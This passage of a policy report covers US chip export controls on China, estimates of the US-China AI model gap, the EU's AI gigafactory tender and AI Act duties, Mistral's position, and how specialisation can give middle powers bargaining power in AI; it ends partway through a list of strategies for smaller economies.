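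Even so, Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a figure that covers all licensed Hopper products. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

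AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China.

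The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, a low price for an H200, that many chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or some of the chips in Hong Kong came through other channels, or the count is too high.

On 16 November, the day before Nvidia's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security also moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips rented in foreign data centres, which the controls had allowed. The new rule, described in The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. If the data centre will not identify its customers, the bureau presumes that the supplier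 knows a licence is necessary. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products.

The bureau defines "large amounts" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (Investing News Network, 2026) estimates that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Since training clusters often hold tens of thousands of chips, the limit would apply to almost any serious effort to train a model abroad.

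A scandal partly explains the timing of the new rule. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows the rules, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days later. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, although Presidents Trump and Xi met on friendly terms the same week.

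### Counts of notable models

Stanford HAI's printed report gives 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025. Its web page, as of November 2026, gives 59 and 35. The figures most likely differ because the printed ones come from a copy of Epoch AI's list made on 12 February 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding models, including older ones. The United States leads by about 1.7 to 1 in both versions.

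The additions matter more for trends. Stanford HAI's own report shows that every major region released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, although The Next Web reported that China's count had doubled from 15 in 2024. The 15 probably comes from the previous year's edition, before Epoch AI had added many of the models released in 2024. China's output appears to grow quickly if one edition is compared with the next, but to shrink if years are compared within a single edition.

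A count also gives minor and major models equal weight. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had 7, yet few people would say Alibaba's were stronger. The counts show that China has many capable developers, but they are a poor measure of how close the best ones are to the frontier.

### The gap between the best models

The 2.7% American lead that Stanford HAI reported for March 2026 is based on which chat answers people prefer. Other researchers measure the gap in time, by how long ago the best American model was as good as today's best Chinese model.

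Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, so it might have reasons to find a large gap, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's independent one.

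The gap may be wider in some fields. In July 2026, British and American government testing bodies examined how well Kimi K3 could find and exploit software weaknesses. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models with strong cyber skills.

Other evidence points to a smaller gap. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, and finds that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind since January 2026. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so China may have caught up a little. But the comparison covers less than a year and includes open models from every country.

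The estimated gap also depends on the method, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a new Chinese model scores 150, and the leading American models scored 148 ten months ago and 153 six months ago. The gap is ten months if measured from the weaker American model and six if measured from the stronger one. A straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of about 8.4 months. Because new models arrive every few weeks or months, the choice of method alone may explain a difference of two or three months between estimates.

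The estimates in months and the 2.7% figure are more consistent than they seem, because votes on chat answers are a poor measure of performance on long or difficult tasks. The best single estimate of the gap is probably seven or eight months for the hardest tasks, and the gap is much smaller for everyday ones. All of these comparisons use released models, so they miss any stronger ones that developers keep private.

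American companies and officials say part of China's progress comes from distillation, or training a model on a rival model's outputs, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. According to Business Standard, the Chinese government rejects the accusation and says the United States is pursuing an AI monopoly while denying China advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

Distillation would help to explain why China stays a fairly constant distance behind the United States. A developer that trains on the leading model's answers can follow closely but needs another method to get ahead. Distillation would also weaken the case for relying on chip controls alone, since Chinese developers would get some of the benefit of American companies' compute by querying their models.

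### Research and robots

China leads in AI publications, citations and patents. Stanford HAI counted 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. American patents still have more influence on later inventions.

Chinese researchers have overtaken American ones in responsible AI, the study of problems such as bias and safety. Selected conferences accepted 812 Chinese papers and 394 American ones in 2025, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*. A year earlier the United States had led by 788 to 322. American research on responsible AI is unlikely to have halved in one year, so some of the change may come from which conferences and papers the count included.

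The two countries also collaborate less on AI research than their size would suggest. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. It compares the number of joint papers between each pair of countries with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each one collaborates overall. Since 2000, joint papers between the United States and China have grown in number but fallen further below the expected level. This gap began widening long before the chip controls, so the controls cannot have caused it.

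China's clearest lead is in industrial robots. It installed about 295,000 in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. That was 54% of the world total and more than eight times the 34,200 installed in the United States. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the number reflects China's manufacturing more than its models. But having so many automated factories gives China more places to use better AI.

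### Whether China is racing for the frontier or for adoption

President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders see the contest in the same way.

Chatham House and others think China is mainly after adoption, and the government's stated goals offer some support for this view. The AI Plus targets concern use, and none requires a Chinese model to be the best in the world. Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

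The H200 chips in Hong Kong are better evidence than the speeches of how urgent the Chinese government thinks the race is. Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. The H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100, so another 600,000 would have raised that total by about 30%. If the government believed the next year or two would decide the race, it would hardly have kept them in storage.

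Those who think China is racing for the frontier point to its companies and its longer-term plans. The 2017 plan's goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 still stands. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's aim is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Chinese developers also go to great lengths to obtain the best chips. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, though this would need independent confirmation.

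China may also emphasise AI adoption because it cannot get enough compute. It has perhaps 10–15% of the world's AI compute, and a sensible government in that position would stress uses that need less. If Chinese factories learned to make good chips in large numbers, Beijing might become much more interested in frontier models.

The evidence fits a division of labour in which the Chinese state prioritises wide use of AI and independence from American suppliers, while a few private companies, with its approval, try to build the most advanced models. Beijing may still want to lead eventually, but its decision on Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that it would accept slower progress in order to have chips of its own.

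### Whether the controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency

Supporters of the controls can show that Chinese developers are short of chips. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Smuggling is further evidence, because people would not pay extra and risk prosecution for chips they could easily buy at home. The November rule also had quick effects. According to CNA, bankers stopped about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, and ByteDance may drop the deal.

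Critics answer that the shortage has not clearly held back Chinese models. The controls began in October 2022, and Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023. Huang argues that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers, while sales there would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The controls gave Alibaba and Tencent a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, and their orders help to pay for Huawei's next chips.

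The steady gap is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because so many chips got past them that nobody has yet observed how Chinese developers perform under controls that work well. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Singh cites, estimates that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of the compute available to Chinese companies by the end of 2026. If both are right, and smuggled chips are still a third of the compute inside China, then about half of the compute available to Chinese companies would come from smuggling or foreign rental.

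China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. The government set up its national chip fund in 2014 and named high-end chips as a weakness in 2017. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and brought private companies into it. It is harder to know how much faster China will master advanced chips as a result, since its factories also have to manage without the best foreign machines.

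The H200 episode counts against Huang's argument. When Washington offered better chips, Chinese companies wanted them, but Beijing held most of them back. Selling chips creates dependence only if the buyer's government allows it. The episode doesn't clearly support the case for controls either, because years of restrictions may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers.

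US chip export controls probably slow Chinese developers now, but they may also help China build a chip industry that no longer needs American products in the 2030s. People who expect the next few years of AI progress to be decisive have more reason to accept that tradeoff than people who expect a long contest.

The rule on foreign data centres should provide better evidence. Its 90-day deadline falls in mid-February 2027. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses most licences, Chinese developers could lose up to a quarter of their compute, and a widening gap later that year would suggest that chips had been the constraint. If the bureau grants most licences, little will change. Officials have not yet explained how they will decide on applications.

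## How the European Union combines public computing with regulation

European companies and governments spend far less on AI than American or Chinese ones, and the EU's central institutions have little money of their own to add. These institutions rely on sharing the cost of large computing centres that European developers can use, and on regulating every company that sells AI in the EU, including American and Chinese ones.

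### From InvestAI to the gigafactory tender

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion, and the EU proposed to add €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, data centres large enough to train very large models.

The tender for up to seven gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026. The EU and its member states offer up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The planned total has grown from the original €20 billion, which was a target for public and private money together, although the American think tank Brookings argues in *Middle power AI agency* (2026) that the public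 commitment has shrunk since 2025. The bigger problem is that little of the public money is certain.

The organiser is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. EuroHPC's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describes two sizes of site, each growing in two phases. The table gives capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same performance.

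| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase, per site | €100m | €200m |
| Further EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |

Only the opening phase has firm funding. The EU will provide €1 billion across all seven sites, and member states must at least match it. The remaining €8 billion or so depends on the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028–2034, which every member state must agree to.

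Seven sites at their minimum full size would together hold the equivalent of 600,000 H100 chips, 25 times the capacity of JUPITER in Germany. JUPITER is the most powerful of the EU's 19 existing "AI factories", supercomputing centres that help researchers and small companies. The seven sites' total would be slightly less than Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing capacity that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

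### Who pays and who gets access

EuroHPC and the member states promise to buy computing time from the gigafactories at an agreed price for five years, with payments starting when a site opens. The EU will not own the sites or pay for their construction in advance, so the companies have to raise the building money themselves. Having a reliable customer should make it easier for them to borrow.

The EU can pay at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and matching national money would bring the public share to 34%. In guidance published before the tender, EuroHPC JU counted chips, storage, networking and cooling as equipment, but not the building. A consortium would therefore have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion of EU money for a large site. EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, so a project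 near that minimum would receive much less.

The firm public share of a project's cost can be small. Portugal, for example, has been negotiating a joint AI gigafactory bid with Spain. Its government has authorised up to €200 million for computing time between 2027 and 2033 and expects EuroHPC to match this in the first phase. ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026) reports that the Portuguese part of the project would cost about €4 billion. Together, the two sums would cover about a tenth of that.

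Some bidders doubt that they can find enough private customers for the rest. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that industry experts told the news portal Reporter that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The experts also objected to splitting capacity equally between training and running models, since about 70% of demand is for running them. This second objection may be a misunderstanding, because the tender's 50–50 split applies to the time that public bodies buy at medium sites, half of it for development tools and half for ready-made AI services. The doubt about demand is more serious, because European companies that only want to use a finished model can already get one from an American cloud provider.

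Start-ups, smaller companies, industry, universities and public authorities are supposed to have access to the gigafactories. The company leading each consortium must be under European control, and each site's own data must stay in the EU and under European law. These conditions address the fear that American authorities could use the CLOUD Act to obtain European data. But large American cloud companies can rent capacity and serve their own customers without meeting most of the sovereignty conditions, although the site must still screen the users. This exemption would help to fill the gigafactories but leave less capacity for European developers.

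The chips will also be mostly American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supply. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reports that companies from the United States, the UK, Japan and India can join the bids. Consortia must plan for European software to be running within four years of opening, but European chips are optional. A gigafactory could therefore protect a hospital's records from a foreign court, but its chip supply would still be exposed to changes in American export policy.

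### Repeated delays

The Commission first planned to open the official call in late 2025 but opened it in July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. EuroHPC then extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It extended the deadline for large sites to 3 December 2026 and then, on 25 November, to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

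Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called the November delay "very regrettable" but said she hoped projects would start within a year. She told reporters that the Commission had expected four or five interested groups but received 77 proposals, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Organising them into consortia takes time. Sites must open within 18 months of signing a contract, so a project that signs in November 2027 could open as late as May 2029.

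### The AI Act's duties on model developers

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, but one part regulates the developers of general-purpose models.

Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-weight models can usually skip the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

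Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category the law presumes a model belongs to if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The threshold is a tenth of the one California uses for frontier models, so a developer whose models are too small for California's law can still face the EU's strictest duties.

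In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how developers can meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

There has been little enforcement so far. The Commission gained the power to fine general-purpose model developers only on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

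The EU has already delayed another part of the law. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the deadline for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Supporters argued that companies could not comply while the technical standards were unfinished. But people assessed by these systems lose 16 months of protection, and companies have learned that the EU can change a deadline at the last minute. The start date for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

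### Whether European rules spread abroad

The EU's influence over foreign AI developers depends partly on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in Europe may follow the European rules everywhere if making two versions of a product is expensive. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent to comply, and many then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.

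The EU's AI rules may not make AI safer in other countries. Schwab and colleagues describe an objection by a researcher named Christoph, who argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. European customers would get full risk assessments and disclosures, and customers elsewhere would get the minimum. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with training a model.

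Another researcher, Iradukunda, replies that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself. If a developer has to train a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so the developer might as well sell the safer model everywhere.

The reply is strongest for measures that a developer cannot confine to one region. A company that protects its model's parameters from theft protects them for every customer, and what it learns from testing a model for dangerous abilities applies everywhere. The reply is weaker for filters that block harmful requests or answers, because a company can run these outside the model and switch them off in some countries. The code can therefore affect AI beyond Europe, but how much depends on which safety measures developers choose.

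A developer can also withhold products from the EU. Meta did this in 2024 with the image-reading versions of its Llama models, because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Brussels effect works only if a company wants European customers enough to accept European rules. Most large American developers evidently do, since they signed the code.

Other governments can also copy EU rules, though they seem to share the EU's concerns more readily than they adopt its legal requirements. Schwab and colleagues compared AI rules in 20 middle powers, counting the EU as one, and found that 16 had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

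### Public purchasing and the Cloud and AI Development Act

European governments could also support AI companies by buying from them. Public bodies in the EU spend about 14% of the EU's GDP on goods and services. A young company with a five-year contract to supply software to a health ministry can borrow against the expected income and learn from how the ministry uses its product. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea adopt binding purchasing commitments and open them to each other's companies, especially for hospitals, electricity grids and railways, where a supplier's nationality can matter more than its price.

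In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to support both computing and demand. When it outlined the law in April 2025, the Commission wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It planned to make permits easier to get and to set a common policy on which cloud services public bodies should buy. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law, which often takes more than a year, so it will probably come too late to help the first gigafactories get permits.

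Favouring European suppliers could make schools and hospitals pay more for a weaker product, and it gives those suppliers less reason to improve. The EU has also promised under international trade rules to open many public contracts to American bidders, with exceptions for security. This preference is therefore easier to defend for services where losing access would be dangerous than for ordinary office software.

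### Lessons from Airbus and Gaia-X

Supporters of a joint European effort in AI often point to Airbus. France and Germany agreed in 1969 to build the A300, a wide-body airliner, and Airbus began as a partnership between French and German manufacturers. Spain's CASA soon joined, and British Aerospace followed in 1979. Governments lent money and tied repayment to sales. The A300 sold badly at first, and Airbus didn't win its first big American customer, Eastern Airlines, until 1978. In 2003 Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time.

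Gaia-X, which Germany proposed in 2019 and launched with France in 2020, was supposed to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. It became an association that wrote standards and certified services, but did not build its own cloud. Its hundreds of members included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which helped to shape the project. The French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021.

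The main difference is that Airbus had a product to sell and a small group of companies responsible for building it. The governments backing it were willing to wait years for orders. Gaia-X needed agreement from many members with conflicting interests, and that agreement didn't require anyone to buy anything. Standards can still be useful, but they don't make up for the lack of a supplier.

The gigafactories partly resemble both projects. Each site will have a lead company, paying customers and a deadline, as Airbus did. But the programme also spreads its money over up to seven sites in at least seven countries, and 18 governments have signed the purchasing agreement. Brookings considers this kind of division Europe's deeper problem, because member states compete to host the computers and get the jobs.

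Airbus also shows that a European project can succeed with American parts, since the first A300s had engines from General Electric. Such a project depends on the supplier continuing to sell. But an airliner can stay in production for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a gigafactory could not wait as long for customers as Airbus did.

### Mistral as the test of a European developer

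Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It is the EU's best-known model developer, but its models are weaker than the leading American and Chinese ones. In 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, became Mistral's largest shareholder by investing €1.3 billion. The investment was very large for a European start-up but small compared with OpenAI's $40 billion round the same year.

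Besides its own models, Mistral now earns money by selling computing capacity in Europe and hosting other developers' models. Brookings sees Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's chips, and on Microsoft as a financier and customer, as evidence that a single European champion is under heavy pressure. A more favourable interpretation is that Mistral is finding a business that does not require it to match OpenAI's spending.

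Mistral may be valuable to European governments as a reserve supplier. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its most powerful models, and access stopped for about two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) describes this as a source of worry in Europe. A European customer running a Mistral model would have been unaffected, but so would one who had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, probably a more capable one. Mistral's advantage over the Chinese models is that a European company can repair and update its models under European law, which a defence ministry may value more than a retailer would.

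Regulation burdens Mistral as well as its American rivals. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause the main parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month, so it evidently thought it could comply. The evidence so far suggests that Europe can support a useful developer that is not at the frontier. It is too early to tell whether the gigafactories would change this, and Mistral would still need to pay for most of the computing it used.

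### The Dublin summit of November 2026

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal European Council meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Mensch told them that Europe had the necessary technology and talent but needed speed, funding and close coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). His company would benefit from all three. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and warned of the dangers of AI, also spoke to the leaders.

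The preparatory note for the meeting listed Europe's dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and models, and raised the question of how public purchasing could support European suppliers, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). French president Emmanuel Macron wanted Europe to give its companies their "first big contracts". The leaders also discussed AI use, since only 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025 (66% in Finland).

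Von der Leyen said that "tech sovereignty" would need at least €500 billion of investment, 50 times the public money planned for the gigafactories, and promised a financing proposal by the end of the month. The leaders committed no new money at the meeting. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that they agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium, one day after bids for the medium-sized gigafactories are due.

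## How specialisation works, and when it gives a country bargaining power

The EU's gigafactories will run mostly on American chips, and Mistral rents out computers as well as building models. In both cases a smaller economy does part of the work itself and buys the rest from abroad. Economists have a well-tested explanation of why this can make a country richer. Many AI strategies promise that specialising will also make the country harder to pressure, but the explanation does not cover when that happens.

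### Comparative advantage

A country has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than other countries do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 engineers can develop either 10 AI models or 100 robot designs a year in a large country, and either 1 model or 50 designs in a small one. The large country is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each model it develops, while the small country gives up 50. If they trade at 20 designs per model, the small country gets a model for 20 designs instead of 50, and the large country gets 20 designs for a model instead of 10.

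So a country can gain from specialising without being the best in the world at anything. How much it gains depends on the price. At 45 designs per model, the small country would still gain, but most of the benefit would go to the large one. The gain also depends on the trade continuing. If the large country stops selling models, the small one will have many robot designs but nobody who knows how to build a model.

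### How researchers measure specialisation

Nobody can directly observe what a country gives up when it makes something, so researchers infer its strengths from what it already produces. The usual tool is the index of revealed comparative advantage, which the economist Béla Balassa popularised in 1965:

index = (field's share of the country's output) ÷ (field's share of world output)

In another invented example, a country publishes 200 AI papers a year, and 30 of them, or 15%, are on robotics. Worldwide, robotics accounts for 5,000 of 100,000 AI papers, or 5%. The country's index for robotics is 15 ÷ 5 = 3. Anything above 1 counts as a specialisation.

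Dividing the country's share of the world's robotics papers (0.6%) by its share of all AI papers (0.2%) gives the same answer. The index's main weakness is that it doesn't measure how much of the field a country produces. Despite this country's score of 3, hardly anyone abroad would notice if it stopped publishing on robotics. A country that published 20,000 AI papers, 900 of them on robotics, would score only 0.9 while writing 18% of the world's robotics papers.

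Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) calculated the index for AI research in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*. They sorted about 494,000 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and compared the six countries that published most. The United States specialises in a wide range of topics, especially language and robotics, while China specialises mainly in computer vision and older statistical methods. Japan specialises narrowly in robotics and manufacturing, and the UK has a few scattered specialities in language processing and classic algorithms.

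Zhou and her colleagues also found that, from one decade to the next, countries were more likely to gain a speciality close to the ones they already had. They treated two topics as close if the same researchers tended to publish on both. Papers that fitted a country's existing strengths well were about four times as likely to be among the most cited 5% as papers that fitted badly. This second finding is less secure because the statistical model did not control for country, and the United States, whose papers do well in citations, has strengths in many topics.

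Studies of patents and investment give similar results. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared countries' specialities in AI patents with their specialities in all patents, using the ten technical classes most common in AI. The two usually matched, and a country rarely specialised in a class within AI before it specialised in that class across all patents. Japan lost several of its general specialities in the most recent period but kept its AI ones, and led in control systems and image processing. *AI Specialization for Pathways of Economic Diversification* (2021) applied the index to private investment in AI companies and matched the results with the goods and services that countries specialise in. A government could use these links to consider which kind of AI would help its existing industries. In a small country, though, one or two large deals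 could determine which speciality the index shows.

Countries' specialities look different when measured by exports. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a World Trade Organization list of 103 goods that AI depends on, which made up 12.4% of world exports in 2023. China specialised in 66 of them, Japan in 64, Germany in 61 and the United States in 53. Japan ranked first because its goods were more complex on average, meaning roughly that fewer countries can make them. However, the ranking adds little to a simple count of specialities, because the score behind it and the count had a correlation of 0.997 across 162 economies.

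Japan looks narrow in research and very broad in exports, and both results may be right. The research data cover only papers from selected journals and conferences up to 2021, before ChatGPT. The export data include goods with many uses besides AI, and they count the full value of a product even if the exporter imported most of its parts. They leave out software, cloud services, the quality of a country's models and how widely people use them.

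Paper counts also do not show which partners a country relies on. Gallo and colleagues found that British and German AI research moved closer to American research and away from Chinese research between 2000 and 2021, while Japan's moved closer to both.

More important for bargaining, none of these measures includes the number of rival suppliers. Taiwan specialised in 52 of the 103 goods and ranked fifth in exports, behind the United States, but the US government worries about Taiwan because of one company's factories.

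### Income and bargaining power

A country earns income by selling its speciality. It also has bargaining power if the buyer would suffer without the sale, because it can then get something in return, such as a model, chips or a say in the rules. In an essay from early 2025, Leicht treats income and bargaining power as partly independent, citing hand weavers, who prospered from cheap machine-made yarn until the power loom arrived. A country can likewise earn money from AI for some years without anyone coming to depend on it.

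A speciality gives a country bargaining power only if there are few rival suppliers, customers would need a long time to replace it, and losing it would hurt a buyer whose decisions matter. Taiwan's chip manufacturing meets these conditions far better than Estonia's educational technology does.

A country's specialisation gives it more bargaining power when few others can supply the same thing. Taiwan's TSMC has two main rivals in making leading AI chips, Samsung and Intel, and both have struggled to win customers for their most advanced processes. Educational software gives a country less power, because almost every rich country has companies that make it and a small team can now build a tutoring product on an open-weight model.

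**Slow substitution.** A school system could change its software over a summer, with some grumbling from teachers. A chip designer that leaves TSMC has to adapt its design to another manufacturer's process, which can take more than a year, and a new factory takes several years to build. (The same is true further up the chain, where ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines.)

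A country's bargaining power depends partly on how much foreign buyers would be hurt if its exports stopped. If Estonian companies stopped exporting software, the customers affected would mostly be schools, and no foreign government would change its policy to get it back. If TSMC stopped exporting chips, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would not have enough for their data centres.

Estonia's speciality may still be a good one, because it can bring in foreign income and improve Estonian schools even if it gives the country no leverage over others. But Estonia can't count on it to secure access to a frontier model during a dispute.

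Taiwan's bargaining power is also limited. Cutting off chip supplies would cost TSMC most of its income and anger the United States, which Taiwan relies on for protection against China, so the threat is believable only in an emergency. Taiwan's chip industry mainly gives the United States a reason not to abandon the island, and this reason will weaken as TSMC makes more chips in America.

Bargaining power also depends on who owns a country's AI companies. Because Google owns DeepMind, the British government cannot offer or withhold its models. Chatham House now regards the sale, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss, though many saw it at the time as a compliment to British AI.

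Using bargaining power can also weaken it. When a supplier cuts off one customer, all the others have a reason to pay for an alternative, even an expensive one. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, after years of American chip controls, is a clear recent example.

### Rival advice for smaller economies

Leicht's essay recommends a bottleneck strategy. He argues that as AI makes intelligence cheaper, whatever AI cannot supply becomes more valuable. He thinks a middle power should buy enough computing to run essential services at home and stay out of the race to build models. It should then find a sector outside AI that limits how much benefit AI can bring and that matters to the rivalry between the great powers. His candidates include inputs for chipmaking, industrial data, robotics and manufacturing in general. He warns against relying on office services, which AI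 may replace.

The bargaining argument is that AI multiplies what an ally's industry can contribute. If AI doubled factory output (an invented figure), an ally whose factories made 100 units without it would add 200 to the alliance. If the United States were only slightly ahead of China, it would have good reason to share its models with such an ally. Leicht advises governments to negotiate early because he expects the terms to get worse.

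Leicht has since put more weight on access. His *Import Imperatives* recommends combining home-built models below the frontier with several import deals for the best foreign ones. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI policy, he proposed that countries offer American developers about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, built within one to two years. In return, any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. Countries would sign these deals with the companies, which would then have a reason to lobby Washington for their foreign customers. His interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that lobbying would help if the American government decided to cut off access in a crisis. Leicht said the deal would protect ordinary commercial access, but conceded that access to more sensitive systems would depend mostly on shared security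 standards.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can still win the race to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Ball has worked on AI policy at the White House, and the advice suits American companies that want customers. But the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, also advises countries to find arrangements that guarantee access, and to plan how to support their citizens if income moves from wages to capital and from their own economies to the ones that build AI. It advises each country to look for a bottleneck as well, so the paper treats good adoption as an addition to specialising.

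Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four approaches, each with a price:

- **Specialise** in one or two parts of the supply chain, and block foreign takeovers of the companies involved. This takes large investment and a good guess about where AI is going.
- **Align** with the United States or China in exchange for access, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States. The junior partner has little room to manoeuvre if its patron's priorities change, and loses access to the other side's technology.
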